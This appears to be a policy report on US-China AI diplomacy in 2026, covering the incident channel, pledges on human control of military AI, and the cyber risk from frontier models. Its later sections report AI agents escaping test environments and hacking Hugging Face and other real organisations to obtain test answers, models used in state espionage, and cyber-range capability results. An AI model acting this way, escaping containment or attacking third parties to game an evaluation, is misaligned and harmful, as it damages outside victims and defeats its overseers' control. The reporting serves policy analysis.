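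| Tariffs | Better treatment for $30 billion of goods each way | A $30 billion reciprocal reduction, and an extension of earlier results from Kuala Lumpur |
| Rare earths | Work continues on American concerns about shortages | Nothing |
| Energy | China plans to import at least 10 million tonnes of US coal in both 2027 and 2028 | Nothing |

The AI passages match almost word for word, except that "SI" and "AI" are swapped. Officials must have drafted them together or worked from the other side's text. The passages are much better evidence than the conflicting Geneva readouts because both governments have now published the same purpose for the talks and the same promise of a channel.

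The two texts that set up the dialogue also refer to its "next exchange", so both governments were apparently counting New York as the first. The texts differ slightly on timing. "By November" could allow a session in October, whereas China committed to November, the month it was due to host Trump.

Only the White House has claimed that both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence". Trump had been promoting the term for weeks, arguing that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", and he said that all US documents would use it. The Chinese government's list of results, published a day after Xi is said to have agreed, uses "AI" throughout.

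The term "super intelligence" could cause trouble in an incident channel. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for the whole field, including chatbots. An official who took the researchers' meaning might decide that a criminal using an ordinary open-weight model to hack into a hospital was not an "SI incident", while a colleague in Beijing working from the Chinese text would have no doubt that it was.

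Washington has been fairly willing to adopt Chinese political vocabulary when describing the general relationship, but Beijing has not adopted American vocabulary on AI. In May the White House described the goal as strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity", and the Asia Group noted that month that the American fact sheet used Xi's phrase about strategic stability. By September the White House had added "respect", a staple of Chinese diplomatic language.

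Neither passage on AI contains the word "cyber" or mentions hacking, software flaws or the release of models. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the White House did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained what kind of notice each side would give the other. The American proposal in New York concerned incidents that could affect national security. That condition is missing from both published texts, so the agreed channel may be broader than the proposal or just less worked out.

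The Chinese list also records, outside its eight numbered results, that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The armed forces would then have an arrangement separate from the AI channel, and a serious cyberattack might fall under either.

On Friday afternoon, a few hours before the White House fact sheet appeared, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, published Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), *Before the first AI crisis*, which reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

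### What Trump and Xi said in public

The agreement came in the same week that Trump publicly rejected new controls on AI. At the UN General Assembly on Tuesday, he opposed any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. On Thursday morning, before Xi arrived at the White House, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also", and ended, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He seems to have meant that prosecution by the Department of Justice under existing law is protection enough.

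Hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi spoke of a joint "capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good", with development "always under human control". Roytburg (2026) presents the two statements together in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. In the meeting, Xi proposed that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times article republished by ChinaTechNews.

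Xi's words are the more welcome to anyone worried about cyber risk, but they commit China to very little. The phrase "human control" does not refer to a specific model, company or test. Roytburg noticed that it closely followed what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before, when Yoshua Bengio asked for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control" and Pakistan's foreign minister also called for human control. Repeating it let Beijing appear as the responsible party without giving anything up. "Misuse or malicious use" is more useful because it plainly covers criminal hacking.

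Trump was partly right about China's position. Both governments had attacked the American companies' calls to slow AI development, each suspecting a trick to help the other. Trump called the fears a "sick conspiracy". The two leaders held similar views on slowing down, but their public language differed widely on whether governments should manage the technology at all.

Roytburg concluded that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy were not fully consistent. But a warning line places no obligations on American companies, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. After the summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post that Stan quotes that the United States favoured dialogue, but "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Under that rule, Washington can exchange views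 and warnings with Beijing but cannot accept an outside body with authority over American companies.

The heads of the leading American companies wanted governments to do more. At the Security Council on 23 September, Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check one another's promises, followed by a global alert system. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. The US and China have begun with the alert system, which Amodei placed last, and have limited it to their two countries.

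### Shenzhen and the missing session

On 28 September, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing had praised the talks after the summit. But by 12 November, seven weeks after the agreement, the two governments were still developing the channel for serious incidents involving either country's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. They also planned to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, which neither September text had promised.

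China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. No public source shows that the AI dialogue held a separate session that month, although both September texts included a promise of an exchange around then. The governments may have counted the Shenzhen gathering itself as that exchange. The South Korean agency Yonhap, in a report carried by The Korea Times, had already interpreted the promise as referring to the leaders' expected meeting there. Officials may also have held a low-profile session. The Chinese readout included only one sentence on the New York session, and outsiders would have known almost nothing about it if Bessent had not spoken to reporters. The lack of an announcement is therefore weak evidence that officials did not meet, but better evidence that any such session produced nothing they wanted to publish.

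Bessent's agenda for November covered safeguards before a model's release, human authority over AI, and incident warnings. The Chinese list of September results already included incident warnings. Xi had said something similar about human authority at the White House, so an agreement in general terms should be achievable.

Neither the September list nor Xi's remarks include anything like safeguards before release, the measure that would matter most for cyber risk. The only time to test and restrict open-weight models is before publication. A promise to do so would also burden China more than the United States, because Chinese companies have built much of their business on releasing such models quickly and cheaply.

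The promise would be awkward for Washington too. Bessent had stressed in May that all of American companies' work with the government on safety was voluntary. To promise Beijing that American models would meet some standard before release, Washington would need either a domestic rule, which Trump rejected in September, or great confidence that the companies would keep cooperating. An exchange of testing methods avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to use them, which may be why that plan appeared first.

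The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies, due in Miami in mid-December. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi each said they intend to attend the summit the other is hosting. The G20 summit is unlikely to produce rules on AI, because the United States, as host, has asked the group not to address the subject. Any progress would have to come from a side meeting between the two delegations.

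### Why the trade negotiators are in charge

The trade channel's great advantage in 2026 was that its negotiators were already meeting. Negotiators who are already preparing a summit can add a proposal for the leaders to consider. After the Filoli summit of 2023, diplomats took six months to hold a single session on AI. In September 2026, Bessent presented the warning proposal on a Sunday, and both governments had announced an agreement by the following Saturday.

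The channel also removes the mismatch that commentators blamed for the poor result in Geneva. In New York, each side sent its chief economic negotiator. Washington made the larger change, replacing emerging-technology officials with the Treasury secretary and the trade representative.

That is a loss of expertise on cyber risk. The Treasury is the lead federal agency for cyber security in the financial sector, so Bessent has a direct interest in attacks on banks. But his department does not test frontier models, run the country's cyber defences or investigate most intrusions, and He Lifeng's economic portfolio does not obviously include those tasks in China either. The two men can agree that a channel should exist, but other people will have to decide what counts as an incident and recognise one at any hour. Neither government has said who will do this.

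Linking the AI talks to trade also exposes them to trade disputes. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington, while Greer was keeping them off the AI agenda. That separation is sensible, but it depends on the same few people keeping the two subjects apart. In July, He Lifeng had used a video call with Bessent to complain about new American trade curbs. If a later round of tariff talks collapses, the AI session attached to it could easily collapse too.

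Under the September texts, either government could hand the technical work on AI to another ministry without reopening the agreement. The Chinese list deals with the economic channel in its fifth item, where the leaders endorse the trade teams' results. AI has its own item, the seventh, after one on cooperation against drugs, and nothing in it puts the dialogue under the trade negotiators. For cyber risk, moving the technical work would probably be an improvement, provided that Bessent and He stayed interested enough to get decisions from their leaders.

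### China's other forum

While it talks to Washington, Beijing is also building the World AI Cooperation Organization, which does not include the United States. China launched it in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, China offers it to the developing world as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies.

The new body extends the argument that Chinese diplomats made at the UN in 2024, when they won support for a resolution on helping poorer countries build up their own AI, and it brings in more countries to make that argument. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member of the body, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as a criticism of chip controls, and of any safety regime that would favour a few leading models over open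 ones. Because Pakistan made the complaint, China did not have to make it just before a friendly state visit.

Open models also have defenders outside China. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company that summer, his team turned to closed American models for help, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests. The team used an open model from China to fight the attack instead. For a government deciding whether to join Beijing's organisation, his account is at least as persuasive as warnings about the dangers of open release.

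The organisation need not compete with the AI dialogue. Washington can warn Beijing about a runaway agent without involving other governments. Problems would arise if the talks moved on to safeguards before release. China could then say that such standards belong in a wider forum where developing countries have a voice, and Kratsios has already ruled out anything resembling global governance. Any standard the two countries agreed on would still have to reach the many others whose companies and criminals can download the same models. China might pass it on through the organisation, but the United States is not a member and told the G20 to stay out of the subject.

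## Pledges to keep humans in control of weapons

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most definite statement about AI that American and Chinese leaders have both made, and it came at their last meeting before Biden left office. The agreement is only a declaration and doesn't require either government to report on its weapons or allow inspections. Two years later, Bessent announced a similar understanding from Shenzhen, which he said covers military action in general.

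### The Lima wording

The White House wrote in its readout that Biden and Xi affirmed a need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It also called on both countries to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

China published two texts. The main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), has the nuclear sentence in almost the same words but doesn't mention other military uses. A few hours later, the ministry's spokesperson added a sentence on those uses in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Together, the two texts nearly match the US wording, whereas the two governments' statements differed far more after Geneva.

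Neither government's sentence about nuclear weapons contains the term "AI", but each appears in a passage about AI. The Chinese original, in the Xinhua report by 韩 and 杨, can also mean that the two countries should keep to a decision to have humans control the use of nuclear weapons. This differs little in practice from the American reading, which the ministry's own English translation follows.

Both governments "affirmed the need" for human control, but they did not define control or promise to do or refrain from anything.

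### What the pledge leaves open

Launching a nuclear weapon involves a chain of work, most of it before the leader decides. The Lima sentence applies to one link.

| Stage | What AI might do there | Under the Lima sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Classify a radar or satellite signal as an attack | Open |
| Advice | Rank targets, predict losses, recommend a response | Open |
| Decision | Choose whether to launch | A human must keep control |
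| Execution | Pass on the order, guide the missile | Open |

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so a leader under apparent attack might have only minutes to choose. If both the warning and the recommended response come from software, the leader still makes the decision, but relies on work that nobody has had time to check. The best-known case of human judgment preventing a nuclear disaster came at the warning stage, in September 1983, when a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a satellite report of American missiles was a false alarm. A country could replace every officer in Petrov's position with software and still comply with the Lima sentence.

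A summit in Seoul on military AI had already produced a broader, non-binding text in September 2024. This "Blueprint for Action" called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). That wording covers actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out, so it would include much of the warning and advice in the table. About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the text, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, but China did not.

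Two months later Xi accepted the narrower sentence. He may have accepted it because it was narrower, although Beijing could also have preferred a bilateral statement to a text that Washington and its allies had promoted. When a reporter in Lima asked whether China's position had changed, Sullivan would only say, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

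For conventional weapons, such as drones and ordinary missiles, the two presidents offered only the sentence about prudence. That sentence sets no standard for judging whether a weapon complies, and few governments would describe their own weapons as imprudent.

### The understanding from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne carried Reuters' report on the interview as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

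Bessent described the understanding in three ways. He said in one sentence that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", but nobody has said what makes an operation major. The first version would require a person to take part whenever a small drone picked out a vehicle, while the third would let the drone do so on its own once someone had approved the operation.

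"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in Lima, because it covers an officer who approves a computer's recommendation every few seconds without time to read it.

By contrast, the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. His statement covers all AI, including civilian systems, and does not mention armed forces. The report presents this as Xi's own remark, and its account of what the two sides agreed lists an action plan for a stable relationship but nothing on AI.

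Xi has used the phrase "under human control" before. 央视新闻's *习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下* (2026) reports that he said it in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a mainly civilian event. He repeated it at the White House in September, and The Business Times (2026) used it in the headline *'Under human control'*. It would be a mistake to read the phrase as a new military commitment.

Bessent's account is compatible with the Chinese readout, since a rule for all AI would include weapons, but the readout does not confirm it. The leaders may have discussed weapons in private and Beijing may have chosen not to publish that part, or Bessent may have given a military meaning to a general remark. On 11 November, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026) reported that his aims for Shenzhen were a channel for risk warnings and an exchange of testing methods, with no military item. Trump said after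 the meeting that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). This looks more like a friendly exchange between two leaders than a text their officials had negotiated.

By late November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

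### Whether the armed forces must obey

No published text from Lima or Shenzhen is a treaty or binds either country's armed forces, and an officer who ignored a readout would break no law. Trump, as president, and Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, command their militaries and could each turn the understanding into an order at any time, but neither is known to have done so.

Domestic rules have more effect on what officers do. The Biden administration had already included an explicit prohibition in a national security memorandum the month before China agreed to the Lima sentence, as GZERO Media noted in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. A Pentagon directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of autonomous weapons. The United States can rewrite these rules without consulting China, and China publishes much less about its own.

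The current American leadership is pushing its forces to adopt AI faster. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo calling for an "AI-first" fighting force in every domain of war. This is consistent with what Bessent described, because a heavily automated force can still keep a person at the point of launch, but it makes the meaning of "involved" more important.

### Is an unchecked promise worth having?

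One argument against the Lima pledge is that it required little of either government. Few leaders would want to give a computer the power to start a nuclear war, and Sullivan himself told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone doing so. If both governments already meant to keep the decision in human hands, the pledge did not change their plans.

Neither government could tell if the other broke the pledge. Whether a human controls a launch depends on software and procedure in the most secret part of a military, and an engineer could change the software with no sign visible from outside. A rival would probably learn of a breach only after a launch. Neither side can therefore safely relax any precaution because of the pledge, and being able to do so is usually the main benefit of an arms agreement.

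Sullivan defended the sentence by saying that "you need to start somewhere". He described a longer-term danger in which two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" about either subject. He called the sentence a foundation for work on both nuclear risk and AI safety, but admitted that he was not predicting further steps and had no assurance that Trump would keep to it.

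This argument has gained modest support at best in the two years since. No second round of the Geneva talks followed. If Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi extended the principle from nuclear weapons to major military operations, which is the sort of growth Sullivan hoped for, but there is no public sign that anyone in Shenzhen was building on the Lima statement. That same day, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima statement and add Russia to it, but Reuters' summary of its contents lists nuclear risk, UN reform, fuel supplies and officials' immunity, and nothing about AI.

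That declaration repeats an older promise, whose record Croucher (2026) traces in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the promise in 1985, and two years later they welcomed an agreement to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. The leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council repeated the promise on 3 January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons.

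Both episodes are weaker evidence than they look. Reagan and Gorbachev already wanted better relations, so the sentence may not have caused the progress. Russia did not strictly break the 2022 pledge, because a government can keep it while threatening its neighbours. The episodes suggest that such declarations can help governments that already want an agreement but do very little to restrain one that doesn't. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the Shenzhen declaration. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American group, called its nuclear sentence positive but said, "We need much more than rhetoric."

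Supporters can also argue that a shared rule gives commanders a standard. A staff officer who objects to an automated system can point out that the president has publicly committed the country to human control, and an official writing requirements for a new weapon can put the rule into the contract. Neither step requires inspections or the other country's cooperation, but both require someone to turn the wording agreed at the summit into instructions that say what the human must know and do.

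A recent American mistake shows why. In October, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which had an obvious interest in an American embarrassment, retold a CNN report about a US patrol on the high seas. An intelligence analyst's chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and the resulting report led the Americans to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear material. They were preparing to board when an officer checked the report again and found that AI had helped to write it. The officer's judgment prevented the boarding, so keeping people in the process helped. Yet the patrol would have met Bessent's standard even if the officer had never checked, because humans were giving the orders throughout. A rule requiring labels on reports written with AI's help would have done more good.

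The Lima pledge is the more believable of the two, because both leaders have strong reasons to keep it. The temptation to cheat is greater with conventional weapons. A missile defence system or a drone swarm may lose if a person must approve each shot, and a commander who suspects that the enemy has dropped this requirement will want to do the same. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding, which is optimistic for a promise about speed in battle that neither side can verify.

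### Cyber operations run by AI

Neither pledge mentions cyber operations. In Lima the two presidents discussed hacking separately. Biden raised Chinese attacks on civilian infrastructure, and Xi replied that there was no evidence for the claim and that China was itself a target. Bessent also treated the subjects separately. In the interview where he announced the Shenzhen understanding, he spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks and said the best defence was a continued American lead.

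The Lima pledge would not stop an AI agent from breaking into an early-warning network and corrupting its data. A human would still decide whether to launch, but based on false information, so both governments could keep the pledge while the danger that worried them grew.

Bessent's version might cover some AI-run hacking, depending on what counts as a major military operation. A destructive attack on a national power grid probably would count. Stealing documents or planting hidden access in the grid for later use probably would not, even though a hacker with that access may need only a few commands to sabotage it. Intelligence services and contractors also do much of the state hacking, and they could say that a military rule does not apply to them.

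Human approval at the start of a cyber operation also may not cover what an AI agent does later. A commander might approve an operation on Monday and leave an agent to choose its own route through foreign networks for the rest of the week. If the agent then spread into a hospital's systems, no human would have decided that it should. When the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, it left autonomous cyber capabilities outside the directive's scope.

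Both pledges concern military decisions, so they don't apply to criminals using a downloaded model or to a company's own runaway agents, like those that attacked Hugging Face in July.

A clear rule could still help after an attack by a state. Suppose the two governments agreed that only a named human may authorise a destructive cyber operation. If American investigators then found an AI agent damaging a power station and traced it to the Chinese military, Washington could ask who had approved it. Beijing would have to admit to a hostile act, admit that it had lost control of its system, or deny the evidence. It might well deny it, as Xi did in Lima. But a government that really had suffered an accident would have a reason to say so quickly.

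## What the cyber risk from frontier models consists of

An attack by a foreign military, a criminal gang or a runaway AI agent can look much the same to the people running the damaged network. But different people are able to prevent each kind of attack, and the two governments do not want to prevent all of them. Talks on "cyber risk" in general would mix criminal attacks and runaway agents, on which Washington and Beijing broadly agree, with military attacks, on which they are opponents.

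The risk has four parts. Governments use AI in their hacking operations, and criminals use it in theirs. AI agents sometimes break into systems without their developer's authorization. Open release or theft can also spread a model's hacking ability to people its developer would have refused as customers. This spread does no damage by itself, but it gives all kinds of hackers a tool that no company can withdraw.

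| Problem | Who could stop it | Do both governments want to? |
|---|---|---|
| State operations helped by AI | The government that orders them; the developer, if the hackers use a model on its servers | No. Each wants to stop the other's and continue its own |
| Criminal use | Police, developers that host models, and whoever repairs the software | Mostly, though less so when a gang's victims are all abroad |
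| Agents acting without authority | The company or laboratory running them | Yes |
| Spread by open release | The developer, before publication | Only in part, because open models are central to China's industry |
| Spread by theft | The developer, with help from its government's security services | Each wants to protect its own companies' models |

### How well the models can hack

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. The model had found and exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. The programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models.

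The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model that month on short puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must take over from start to finish. The range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. On the range, it took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

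A newer version did better a month later, solving the same range in six of ten attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", an industrial equipment range that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Neither range had human defenders or a penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but would not say whether the model could succeed against a well-defended one.

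Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from writing code to exploit it, two skills the debate had conflated. To measure the second skill, Epoch combined about 15 sets of tests into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

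The gain in finding flaws was harder to measure. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded rose to 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the model family's abilities were real but that the practical gain in finding flaws was uncertain.

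This is still bad for defenders because many organisations take weeks or months to patch a known flaw. The flaw does no harm until someone can exploit it, so if a model can write the attack quickly, those organisations lose much of that time.

Models' cyber capabilities are also improving faster than before. AISI measures how long a cyber task models can complete with 80 percent reliability, based on the time a human would need for it. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

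AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, removes one objection to earlier ranges such as The Last Ones, which contains a deliberate path for the attacker to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a corporate network whose design had passed a security review and in which the builders had planted no way through. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra breached it in all 12 attempts, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

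The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the reasons for caution: the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The public version has safeguards, and a real company might notice the intruder. Still, succeeding in all twelve runs on a network with no planted route is a large advance on three out of ten in April.

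### State operations

The best-known case of a government using AI to hack comes from Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its model Claude that September and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number.

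Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic hosts Claude and could see what the hackers asked it to do, so the company's account of the model's role is good evidence. Its account of who the hackers were is weaker, because it did not publish the technical evidence that outside investigators would need to check it. A Chinese official can also point out that Anthropic has long argued for a tough US policy on China.

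Beijing's standing answer to charges like this one is the answer Xi gave Biden in Lima, which leaves diplomats with nothing to negotiate.

A more recent claim is less reliable. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that suspected Chinese hackers had "reportedly" used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is a consultancy with a large business in American defence and intelligence, and the paper urges the United States to achieve lasting "cyber overmatch" by speeding up both attack and defence.

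State cyber operations are the least promising subject for a joint effort. China was breaking into American networks long before AI could help, and the United States also spies through computers. Neither government is likely to give up AI tools that make its intelligence service faster. At most, each could agree to leave certain targets alone.

Companies can act in the meantime, as Anthropic did when it closed the accounts it had identified and warned the organisations affected. But these measures work only as long as the hackers need Anthropic's model. A state group that loses its accounts can run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no company monitors its use.

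### Criminal use

Criminals want many of the same abilities for different purposes. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then demand payment. A campaign of that size would previously have needed a team.

AI lowers both the skill and the money a criminal needs. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the price of a full run on AISI's cyber ranges, whether or not the run succeeded. A run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which got less far. A gang hoping to extort a hospital could easily afford any of these sums.

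These prices exclude the work of choosing victims, breaking into their networks, avoiding detection and collecting the money without being traced by the police. AISI's ranges start with the attacker already inside the network. The figures therefore support a prediction of more attacks on badly defended organisations, such as small hospitals and town councils, but are little help in predicting attacks on a large bank.

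Both governments have reason to want these crimes stopped, and Bessent and Xi have each said so in general terms. But police tend to put less effort into pursuing a gang that robs only foreigners, and a government may even find such a gang useful. The effect of a promise to cooperate against AI-enabled crime would therefore depend on whether each country pursued hackers on its own soil whose victims were in the other.

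### Agents acting without authority

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. The company did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it.

OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of several models, including an unreleased one running without the usual safety filters. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the models escaped their test environment, identified Hugging Face as a likely source of the test's answers, and broke in. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI.

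The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users download. Its log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. AI-based monitoring had alerted Hugging Face, which rebuilt the affected machines and reported the break-in to the police.

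eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported at the end of July that the agent had also got into accounts at four other public services. The two companies at first gave different explanations of how the agent had entered Hugging Face's systems. Although both wanted to explain what had happened, they needed time to agree on basic facts.

Other organisations besides OpenAI have lost control of agents. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents undergoing a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One of the models was Anthropic's Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) listed similar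 incidents at Anthropic and Meta. An OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian Medicare portal in June.

AISI then ran a safer experiment in which another AI simulated the whole test environment, so nothing the tested models did could reach the outside world. AISI asked the models only to complete a cyber evaluation. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The testers had turned off the filters meant to block such behaviour, so the result shows what the model tries to do without them, and public users would see less of this behaviour.

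The developer can do the most to prevent these accidents because it decides where its agents run and what they can reach. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the breach that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Its plan includes tighter network controls, stronger confinement, and monitoring of the models' written reasoning, none of which requires a treaty.

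Testing creates some of the cyber risk. Evaluators measure how well a model can hack by giving it hacking tasks, often with its safeguards removed so that refusals do not hide its ability. If the US and China agreed on safeguards before release, as Bessent wanted, laboratories in both countries would probably run more such tests. The agreement would need to cover the security of the testing as well as its content.

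The two governments' interests match best on this part of cyber risk. No government gains when a company's AI agent attacks a third party by mistake, especially if the target belongs to a foreign government. Laboratories may still resist precautions that slow them down. AISI's list included no Chinese developer, which could mean that Chinese laboratories have been luckier or more careful, or only that they disclose less.

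### Spread through open release and theft

In its July comparison, AISI called the risk from releasing a model with dangerous abilities "persistent and irreversible". Government tests show how close China's best open-weight models are to having such abilities.

| Chinese model | Result | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About equal to Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks | A lag of five months |
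| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Step 11 of 32 on The Last Ones, on average | A lag of four months on short tasks and almost seven on ranges |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Step 17 on average; one full takeover in ten attempts | The best models averaged step 28.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Three full takeovers in ten attempts on a new range, "Doing Life" | Mythos 5, from June, managed two in ten |

In July, Kimi K3 was still clearly weaker than the best American models at exploiting browser flaws. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, and it never took full control of the target. The best American models took full control on an average of 20.

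Moonshot seems to have anticipated trouble with its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model on 24 October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own test, higher than its predecessor but below the 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

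This is welcome evidence that a Chinese company will accept some loss of performance to reduce misuse. But Moonshot's promise covers only the release of weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed American models set that frontier, so Moonshot could release weights for any model up to their level without breaking its promise.

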